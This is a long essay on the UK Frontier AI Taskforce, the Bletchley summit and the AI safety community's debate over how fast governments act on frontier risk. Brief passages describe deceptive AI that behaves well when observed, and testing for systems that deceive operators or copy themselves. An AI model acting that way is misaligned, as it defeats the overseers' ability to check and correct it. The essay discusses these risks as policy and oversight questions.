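# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley Summit as a Model of AI Safety Influence on Government

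## What the British government did in 2023

In March 2023 the British government, led by the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, published a plan for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) that mentioned existential risk only once, as an unlikely event for officials to monitor. Over the next seven months, the government took up the idea that the most capable AI systems might cause a catastrophe. It built a research team inside a ministry to test such systems. The team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 1 and 2 November the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a statement on the risks, the Bletchley Declaration. The Taskforce then became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

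People who want governments to prepare for dangerous AI disagree about what to conclude from this episode. Some think it shows that a government can change course quickly. Others attribute what happened to circumstances particular to Britain, to a small and unaccountable network, or to how little a country gives up by signing a declaration.

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published a week before the summit, defined "frontier AI" as AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model therefore stops being frontier AI when better ones appear. In 2023 the term mainly covered large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text), such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

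The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who worked on catastrophic risks from AI before governments took much interest. They worry about misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon, and about loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The movement has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. When a government puts these dangers ahead of the harms of AI already in use, such as biased recruitment software, its approach can be called a frontier-risk framing.

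### The March white paper and the April money

The government set out its regulatory policy on 29 March in a white paper, a formal statement of plans on which it invites comment. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers proposed five principles for anyone developing or using AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
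- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Ministers planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation. Existing regulators would apply the principles within their own fields, using the powers they already had. For example, if a recruitment firm used software to shortlist candidates, the equality and data protection regulators might issue joint guidance on how to do so fairly. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later on, but said they would drop the idea if the voluntary arrangement worked.

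The policy focused on uses of AI more than on the technology itself. Ministers discussed foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of data and then adapted to many tasks, and warned that placing too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation. In a box about a proposed central unit for tracking AI risks, they said the unit would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They added that a pro-innovation policy involves tolerating some risk.

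The Taskforce began as an industrial project. Ministers first mentioned it in March, in an update of the government's foreign and security strategy, and gave it a budget on 24 April. According to the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go to infrastructure for foundation models and to buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The government aimed to build "sovereign" national capabilities and spread the technology through the economy. The release cited an estimate that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. The government modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and its head would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

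The April plan included safety. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the safety and reliability of AI systems the greatest capability Britain could develop, and said the Taskforce would prioritise it. Her reason was commercial, since she thought the public and businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it.

### The change of tone in May and June

On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies the government regarded as the most advanced developers. According to their joint statement (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement still contained praise for the white paper's "agile" approach. The chief executives agreed to work with the Taskforce, whose tasks now included developing approaches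 to AI safety that other countries could learn from.

Two weeks later Sunak announced the summit. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 June, referred to the dozens of experts who had compared AI's potential to endanger humanity with that of pandemics and nuclear weapons in a one-sentence statement the week before. In the release, Sunak, who was due to meet President Biden in Washington that day, said that no one country could do the work alone. The release also promoted Britain as a competitor in AI, presenting its departure from the EU as an advantage that let it act faster on AI and welcoming new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

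In *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) now described the £100 million as funding for AI safety, telling an audience of technology companies that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Without such access, outsiders can test a model only after its release, and only through the public product. Sunak wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, but he proposed no regulation in the speech.

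On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had founded the concert-listing company Songkick and had co-written an annual survey of AI progress since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes safety research before the summit as a key focus of his job. Ministers delegated authority to him so that he could make decisions quickly. Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

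### From the renaming to the eve of the summit

Hogarth published his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), on 7 September, the same day the Taskforce changed its name. The report described "a start-up inside government" whose mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. Such evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as how much it can help someone break into a computer network. Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise be assessing their own models. His staff and partners came partly from the AI safety community, and he put their combined experience of frontier AI at more than 50 years. When he arrived in June, the ministry had employed one researcher with such experience.

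The original purposes did not disappear with the old name. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement of 19 September, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords that the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. He also listed strengthening British AI capability and putting frontier models to use in the public sector among its tasks. The government had by then published five objectives for the summit:

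1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
2. a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
3. safety measures for individual organisations to take
4. areas for joint research, including the evaluation of models
5. a showcase of the good that safe AI could do

Officials then narrowed the agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* named misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk the meeting would focus on.

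Sunak made his fullest case for acting on AI risk at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) spoke of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the experts' statement from the spring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk now and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the developers themselves were warning of the danger and leaders had a responsibility to act.

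Sunak proposed building expertise within the state. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, partly to encourage innovation and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would instead turn the Taskforce's work into the world's first AI Safety Institute. At the summit he would propose an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, an idea he took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He also defended inviting China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out one of the leading AI powers.

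The companies published their safety policies the next day. Donelan had requested them in September, asking about nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as a company makes its models more powerful. The government published its own guide to good practice alongside the policies. In *Leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices they counted in the guide and found that the companies fell short. By the end of the summit, the government listed seven companies as having published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

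### Who came to Bletchley Park

About 150 people took part in the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The guest list, which the government published on 31 October as *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, among them the United Nations and the European Commission, and 46 entries under academia and civil society. The Chinese government attended, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent were also on the list.

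The 46 included AI safety organisations such as the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of the field. They also included groups better known for work on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of the 40 companies and industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

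### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments agreed to the Declaration on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) starts with the benefits of AI, then covers the risks of systems already used in areas such as housing, employment, education, health and justice. The signatories list human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that need attention, and also warn of manipulated or deceptive content. They call all these issues critically important.

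The fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration covers frontier AI. The signatories see substantial risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. Most accounts of the summit quote the next sentence, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction", although Sunak had used the first in a joint statement in May and quoted the second six days before the summit.

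The Declaration creates no legal duties. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and they soften their undertakings with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Their agenda is to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies, which may differ according to each country's circumstances and law. They assign developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourage them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities. The text sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. The governments also endorse a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which is close to the language of the March white paper. They promise to meet again in 2024, the only date in the text.

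Ten of the 28 countries that signed are European in a broad sense: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Four are in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States) and three are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). The other eleven are Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU also signed in its own right. New Zealand was invited but did not join until October 2024.

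### The testing agreement and the scientific report

A smaller group met on the second day and agreed on a plan for testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU and ten companies. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part.

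Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone other than the developer tests frontier models for dangers to national security, safety and society, before and after release. Depending on their circumstances, they would "plan" to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods and pass results to other countries where a model would be in use. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The published terms do not specify how long before release a tester would get a model, or what would happen if a test went badly. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the deal a "historic agreement", but Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that "voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability".

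All the countries present also backed the scientific report that Sunak had proposed. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a group of academics in writing a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on deep learning. A panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise the group. The academics would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

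The UK government's Chair's Summary recorded "a range of views" among participants on which risks should come first, with some arguing that AI's effects on society were themselves an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. It also recorded proposals that went well beyond the agreements and that participants left for later meetings. Several people wanted to put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing in due course. Someone suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and require it to pass through "gates" before release. Another proposal was for governments to test models early in training. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full summit in a year's time.

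### The AI Safety Institute

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute during the summit. Hogarth stayed on as chair, the Taskforce's researchers formed the core of the staff, and its advisory board went on to advise the Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament, states that the Institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Institute would evaluate advanced models, do safety research and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The rest of the Taskforce's original work, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability, went to the ministry.

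Its evaluators would begin with four subjects: help that a model might give to criminals or weapon-makers, harm to society such as manipulation and discrimination, how well a system's safeguards withstood attack, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as a system deceiving its human operators or copying itself.

The Institute's powers were narrow. "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation," ministers wrote. Its staff would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Under the government's working definition, an evaluation was not a pass/fail test. The Institute also depended on the companies for access to their models. They had pledged to give the Taskforce access, and the government would "seek" the same for the Institute, its successor.

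The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed that much. It also offered the Institute priority use of new public supercomputers, including one at Bristol.

The government's approach to regulation did not change after the white paper. On 9 November, ministers promised in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) to publish their response to the consultation by the end of the year.

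## The view that Britain showed governments can be moved quickly

Many people in the AI safety community had expected governments to ignore the danger from advanced AI or notice it too late. The events of 2023 surprised them, and some concluded that they had badly underestimated what a state could do once its leaders took the danger seriously.

### The expectation that governments would do nothing

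For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the field's mistakes, three said it had underestimated the value of winning over the public and getting policy passed. McLean wrote that most of the field had long considered governance work "a dead end", hoping instead to solve the technical problem itself and have the first developers of human-level AI adopt the solution. One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, put this down partly to mistrust of governments among rationalists, the community around the online forum LessWrong, which overlaps heavily with AI safety. Another, Holly Elmore, suspected that people favoured technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work. The interviews were not a representative survey, and McLean could not interview anyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian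 non-profit whose staff were among the most pessimistic in the field.

The expectation also followed from a theory of how AI would develop. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described a small team in a basement building a program that eventually becomes clever enough to rewrite itself. He thought it might then surpass human abilities within weeks or even hours. In that scenario, outsiders would have nothing to react to until it was too late. In 2017 he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning no event that would let everyone know it was time to act and that they would not look foolish for doing so.

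Others expected visible disasters but assumed that the public would barely react. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, published a scenario in which a virus designed with AI killed about 1,000 people and the news faded as quickly as news of an oil spill. The philosopher Stefan Schubert found this implausible because he thought people would be far more frightened by a new and poorly understood technology than by a familiar kind of accident. In 2016, he had coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to assume that humanity will not react to an approaching large disaster.

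Few people had prepared for an opening because so few expected one. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a LessWrong member asked why nobody had spent the preceding years planning how to persuade the wider public, even though the community had worked hard to reach experts in neighbouring fields.

### Barnett's argument that regulation will come by default

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, challenged the old expectation most directly. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the summit, Barnett (2023) called it "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and argued that events had shown it to be false. He expected society to give AI something close to the attention it deserved.

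Barnett's argument is the best-known statement of the optimistic view. His leading example was the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed two days earlier, which instructed federal agencies without a new law from Congress. He listed the British summit second, followed by the experts' statement on extinction, a congressional hearing, the media coverage of language models and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He did not discuss the Taskforce or the Bletchley Declaration.

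Barnett's main point was that politicians were already responding to AI in 2023, when it was still fairly harmless and its effect on the economy was tiny. He expected the response to grow as companies put more powerful systems into wide use and more people became afraid of losing control of them. He thought societies had treated many earlier technologies the same way. He assumed that people often think ahead and take advice from well-informed experts, and that they don't need special persuasion to care about being killed. He also assumed that AI's abilities will improve noticeably over years, so researchers can demonstrate failures before the worst ones happen.

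The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If AI improved as abruptly as Yudkowsky had imagined, the early signs of concern in 2023 would be weak evidence about whether governments could keep up.

To make his view testable, Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. A deceptive model behaves well under observation while pursuing a different goal. Regulators might, for example, require developers to test a model in a realistic simulation or have a second model check its answers for lies. Barnett did not claim that these methods would always work, but he expected regulators to tighten the rules if evidence accumulated that deception was hard to catch.

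Barnett concluded that if strong regulation is coming anyway, one more campaigner for it adds little, and that person could do more good by improving the rules. He worried about laws like the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with support from both parties. The law banned bypassing digital locks even where the copying itself was legal, and critics think it discouraged research in cryptography. He therefore preferred careful, expert-guided policymaking to broad public advocacy.

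By April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett described himself as more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and "less likely to support heavy regulations on AI". His forecast is somewhat more credible because he wasn't hoping for heavy regulation, though his views also gave him a personal reason to discourage campaigning.

### What his readers answered

The replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett also posted the essay, were mostly friendly. Sammy Martin went further than Barnett, who had considered two ways society might fail on deception. Policymakers might not worry about it, or they might worry but let superficial tests reassure them. Martin pointed to the new Institute's plan, published during the summit, to test for abilities such as "deceiving human operators". A major government was paying for tests of deception before anyone had seen a real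 case of the kind researchers feared most. He declared the first possibility "empirically falsified" and thought the second nearly was, because the Institute intended to work with specialists such as Apollo Research who took the problem very seriously.

Martin was right about the first, because by November 2023 at least one government cared about deceptive AI. The second was still open, because the Institute had published a plan but had no results. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing system "robust to deceptive alignment", meaning one that a deceptive model could not fool. The Institute's plan was a list of research topics, so it could not refute Habryka's prediction, which was about whether the tests work and whether anyone must pass them.

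Martin also thought that governments had not acted on AI because officials had not yet seen what seemed obvious to specialists. Once they did, Martin expected them to act on it in some manner, though perhaps not well. The old pessimism was understandable, since someone who had found the importance of AI obvious in 2021 and then watched governments do nothing might easily conclude that they were incapable of acting.

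A forum member writing as JWS blamed the community's politics. He described the rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area as technology-loving libertarians who assumed that governments do not know what they are doing, though he admitted that this was a harsh stereotype. He added that people who expected a very sudden leap in AI had no reason to think about governments, and that several influential forecasts of AI progress left out the possibility that society would react and slow it down. Barnett replied that he broadly shared the libertarian background but had still expected regulation, because governments usually regulate frightening new technologies, often clumsily.

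Harrison Durland asked for a list of past cases in which people had inferred from "lots of political gesturing and talking" that real action would soon follow, or a base rate for how often it did. He accepted that people who had expected governments to do nothing useful should change their minds somewhat. But he feared that action on AI would be "delayed, watered down, and/or diverted to less-existential risks" before governments moved on to the next crisis.

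The most serious gap in Barnett's argument is that nobody in the thread supplied the list. A government can start by giving speeches and hosting a summit whether it will eventually pass strict laws or soon lose interest. Without knowing how often each happens, a reader cannot tell how strong the speeches are as evidence.

Two other replies questioned Barnett's claim about a default. Ulrik Horn suspected that politicians were paying attention partly because effective altruists had funded the organisations that advised them, so the attention might fade if the funding went elsewhere. Greg Colbourn, who thought only a worldwide pause would be safe enough, was worried that a moratorium had not been under consideration at Bletchley Park.

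### How people judged the summit itself

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, listed four successes after the summit: the Declaration, the testing agreement with the companies, the promise of two more summits, and foreign partners for the Institute. The United States was setting up a sister body, and Singapore had agreed to work with Britain. Hogarth was judging his own work against four goals he had set.

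Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had a firmer basis for his verdict, because he had published a list of aims in July after running a workshop with his colleague Ben Garfinkel. They had wanted:

- shared statements from governments
- the beginnings of new international institutions
- wider use of British policy ideas
- commitments from AI companies
- better understanding of the risks
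- an agreement to keep meeting

Heim concluded that the summit had succeeded, although he thought it was too early to say whether British policy ideas would spread. He saw the British and American institutes as the seeds of the new institutions. He had also called the summit a possibly fleeting chance to bring China into AI governance, and China attended. His list is good evidence that the summit achieved what well-informed supporters had asked for. They had not asked for binding rules, and Heim wrote afterwards that he hoped regulation would come next.

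Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had more mixed views. He thought the summit was highly positive compared with having none, but disappointing compared with what it might have been. He would have preferred "existential" or "extinction" to the Declaration's "catastrophic", but decided that the weaker word "will have to do". He said that six months earlier he would have been thrilled to hear that governments would get so far. He saw real substance in the companies' published safety policies, and he was willing to call the meeting a success because of the two further summits.

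Mowshowitz complained that Sunak, who had talked openly about extinction in October, left it out of his closing speech at Bletchley Park, presumably to keep everyone on board. He also complained that Britain had announced little domestic policy, and that national security officials, whose support governments would badly need, seemed to care only about misuse by foreign adversaries. The summit had certainly raised awareness, but he warned that the phrase is "often code for not actually doing anything". He would not be surprised if people remembered the summit five years later either as a watershed or as a day when nothing important happened.

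Calum Chace, a writer on AI, thought the summit's lasting legacy was a change in what politicians could say. World leaders had spoken publicly about AI as an existential risk. "The taboo is broken," he wrote, and he believed there was "no going back". He conceded that the US and French presidents and the German chancellor had stayed away, and that the Declaration was vague about what anyone should do. But he thought one meeting could not be expected to both raise so large a question for the first time and answer it.

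Once leaders can mention a subject without embarrassment, that change may be easier to preserve than a policy, because a minister can cancel a programme more easily than make colleagues forget an idea. But Chace's claim is only about what leaders can mention, so it isn't evidence of what they will spend money or political support on.

### Funders and organisations that changed their plans

The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the strongest statements of the optimistic view at a conference for effective altruists in February 2024. In *The Precipice Revisited* (Ord, 2024), he described "an amazing shift in the Overton window in just 16 months". The Overton window is the range of ideas that people in politics can treat as respectable. He traced the shift from American limits on chip exports in October 2022, through ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings, to the executive order, the Bletchley Declaration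 and the two national institutes. By the end, he said, many leaders in AI and politics accepted existential risk from AI as a major global priority.

Ord was impressed by how fast governments moved, but he called the overall picture mixed. He thought better governance had reduced the risk from AI, while the race between the largest technology companies had increased it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for people who want to do good, he was still unsure whether the risk had gone up or down since he wrote his book on existential risk. He said the biggest effects on safety had come from fairly random facts about the technology, such as its training on human writing, rather than from deliberate attempts to steer it.

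Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, treated the new institutes as a reason to revise its priorities. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), explained that the organisation judges causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. A problem is tractable if funding can produce progress on it. Berger cited new legislation, high-level international meetings and the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan as evidence that AI risk had become more tractable. He concluded that the case for spending more on global catastrophic risks had grown stronger.

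Britain was only part of that calculation. Open Philanthropy had less money available than at the end of 2021, and another major funder of the field had collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, leaving more good projects unfunded. Berger also had a stake in the conclusion, since he credited groups that Open Philanthropy had funded with contributing to the summit.

MIRI changed course most sharply. After spending most of its history on technical research, it announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) that policy and public communication would probably take priority. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than his colleagues had expected. He described a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking guests how likely they thought doomsday was.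 MIRI now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, staff explained that they had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and relatively more hopeful about governments.

Bourgon's list of what had changed his colleagues' minds does not include Britain, the Taskforce or Bletchley. His examples are American, apart from the public statements by AI scientists and the power of the new models. MIRI's case is therefore evidence that the political shift of 2023 changed strategies, but it is poor evidence that Britain's part in that shift did. Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the change at MIRI. She doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years and wanted research to remain central to the institute's work.

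Barnett and MIRI drew opposite lessons from much the same events. Barnett thought that governments were already paying attention, so campaigners could stop trying to alert them. MIRI's leaders thought that people had only begun to listen, so it was worth talking to them much more. They disagree because they differ on how hard the technical problem is. The trend of 2023 looks adequate if ordinary regulation can handle that problem, leaving the details to work out, but governments had barely started if it requires a worldwide halt.

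### The steps that Britain seemed to demonstrate

These writers did not publish a manual, but their accounts and Hogarth's reports fit together into a method that campaigners elsewhere might copy.

1. People whom politicians cannot easily dismiss give a warning. In Ord's account, the decisive voices were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, followed by the one-sentence statement on extinction and a similar one from the Elders, a group of former world leaders.
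2. Someone at the top of government adopts the issue and protects it. Chace thought it took political courage for the British government to keep long-term risks on the summit's agenda while pressure groups insisted that present harms mattered far more.
3. The leader gives a small unit money and the freedom to act quickly. Hogarth's direct line to the prime minister meant that he did not have to win over every layer of a department.
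4. The unit hires people who understand the technology. Hogarth wrote in his second progress report that persuading leading researchers to join had been his hardest task. He could not match the companies' pay and offered them the mission. In the seven weeks after his first report, his team's combined experience of frontier AI rose from 50 years to 150.
5. Companies let the unit test their models, which gives the government knowledge that does not come from the companies' own reports.
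6. The government brings other countries together and shows them what it has learned. At Bletchley Park, the Taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

Each step is supposed to make the next one easier. A famous scientist's warning makes it politically safer for a prime minister to act, the prime minister's support attracts recruits, and a government with expert staff has something to offer at an international meeting. Other governments can then build similar units. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from November 2023, described new bodies in Britain and the United States and called it encouraging that Singapore, which has strong ties with China, was setting up its own AI evaluation programme.

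Events in Britain did not follow this order exactly. The companies promised Sunak access, and he announced it six days before the government appointed Hogarth and well before Hogarth had a team. At the end of October, Hogarth was still working with the companies to secure that access. Someone copying the method might therefore find technical staff more useful for getting a company to keep a promise than for obtaining one.

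Sunak could take every step without a new law: spending money, appointing a chair, recruiting staff, asking companies for voluntary help and sending out invitations. That largely explains the speed, but it also makes the episode limited evidence of how quickly governments can pass binding rules. Such rules would impose costs on companies, which would have reasons to resist, and legislators would have to agree on the details. An international meeting also does not settle relations between the countries that attend. TIME (2023), in a review of the year's AI policy, noted that both the United States and China had attended the summit but that further cooperation was "far from guaranteed".

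Optimists can accept all this. They need only claim that the first steps came much faster than almost anyone had predicted, and that first steps make later ones more likely. Habryka took roughly that position in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (Habryka and Soares, 2023), a conversation that autumn with Nate Soares, then MIRI's president. He complained that "nothing actually concrete has happened" and did not expect the companies to slow down within a year, but he felt much more hopeful than he had nine months earlier. He thought governments might burden AI with enough paperwork to give the world perhaps ten extra years, as he believed they had slowed many other industries without intending to stop them.

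Soares compared the summit to the Uranium Committee, the small, slow group that the US government set up in 1939 to look into nuclear fission. Such a committee sometimes turns into a Manhattan Project. He agreed that governments had taken first steps that can lead to more, but he could think of cases where nothing followed. The pandemic killed millions, yet his friends' bills to prepare for the next one could not find a sponsor in Congress. Ord said in his talk that many people in biosecurity had expected a burst of spending on biological defence after COVID-19, followed by neglect, but even the burst never came. He said spending was disappointingly weak in Britain and worse in the United States. A handful of cases is too few to establish Durland's base rate, but the pandemic is a worrying precedent because governments did little even after the disaster had happened.

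### How much a cluster of events should change a forecast

An example with invented numbers helps separate the parts of this disagreement. Suppose that in early 2023 a strategist thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will eventually put binding rules on frontier AI developers. Then a government makes a dramatic move, such as signing the Bletchley Declaration. The strategist judges such a move twice as likely in a world where binding rules are coming as in one where they are not.

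A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. Evidence that is twice as likely if the rules are coming than if they aren't doubles the first number, giving odds of 6 to 7, or about 46%. The strategist should become noticeably more hopeful, but should still think it slightly more likely than not that the rules will never come.

If we add two more events of the same strength, say the American executive order and the creation of the British Institute, and all three are independent evidence, the odds double three times, from 3:7 to 24:7. The chance rises to 77%. Independent here means that, once we know whether binding rules are coming, learning about one event doesn't help us predict the others.

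But suppose that one cause, such as alarm over ChatGPT, produced all three events, and that any government alarmed enough to do one was certain to see the others happen too. The second and third events then add no evidence, and the chance stays at 46%. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. If, after accounting for the first event, each later one were only 1.25 times as likely in a world heading for binding rules as in one that was not, the chance would be 57%.

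The real events were probably closely connected. Barnett himself argued that impressive new language models had prompted most of them. The events also affected one another. Chace noted that the Americans announced their own institute on the eve of the British summit, and Heim thought the summit had pushed companies into releasing their safety policies. Anyone who counts the order, the Declaration, the institutes and the policies as four independent signs of seriousness will probably be overconfident.

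The doubling is also open to question. It depends on how often governments make such moves and then do nothing, which is what Durland wanted to know. If governments that never regulate sign declarations just as readily as those that do, signing is no evidence and the chance stays at 30%. Spending money and hiring staff are stronger evidence than signing, because they require a government to give something up.

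A person's initial estimate of the odds matters as well. Soares told Habryka that events had perhaps doubled humanity's odds of coming through safely, "from ~0% to ~0%". He was talking about survival, which is a harder test than regulation, but the arithmetic is the same. Someone who starts at 1% and doubles the odds ends up at about 2%. Two people who agree entirely about the strength of the evidence from 2023 can therefore respond differently, with one reorganising a career around it and the other barely changing plans.

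A common cause weakens the case for Britain as a model more than it weakens Barnett's forecast. If progress in AI is what moves governments, further progress should move them further, whatever happened at Bletchley Park. But a campaigner who copies the British steps in another country when AI is not in the headlines may find that they no longer work.

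## The view that British politics made it possible

ChatGPT alarmed people in many countries in early 2023, but the British government was the first to set up a unit for testing frontier models and the first to call an international summit about their dangers. Some observers attribute this to Britain's circumstances. As prime minister, Sunak had a lot of freedom to act, and his government had a recent example of how to get around normal procedure. He liked technology, had little time left to make his mark, and led a country looking for a new role after leaving the EU. He also met little resistance at home. If Britain needed most of these conditions to move so fast, campaigners elsewhere have less to copy than the optimists believe.

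### A prime minister who needed no new law

A British prime minister normally leads the party with a majority in the House of Commons and can create, merge or close ministries without an Act of Parliament. In February 2023, Sunak set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the Taskforce.

In Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 interview with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, he described how he used this freedom. After the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited him in May 2023, he thought it over that night and told his staff the next day that they had to do something. He wanted to bring world leaders together within six months. The plan went ahead although some officials were nervous, a reaction he compared to a line from the sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*, "That's brave, Prime Minister".

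Sunak chose both his summit envoys from outside the ministry. When the start-up investor Matt Clifford gave evidence to MPs a week after the summit, he had arrived at the ministry ten weeks earlier and was going back to his company that Friday, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The other envoy, Jonathan Black, was at Oxford University, on leave from the civil service.

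Other leaders have some of this freedom. Biden used it to issue his executive order on AI, but he had less control over money, which Congress allocates. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists $10 million for the American institute in 2024–25, compared with £100 million for the British one.

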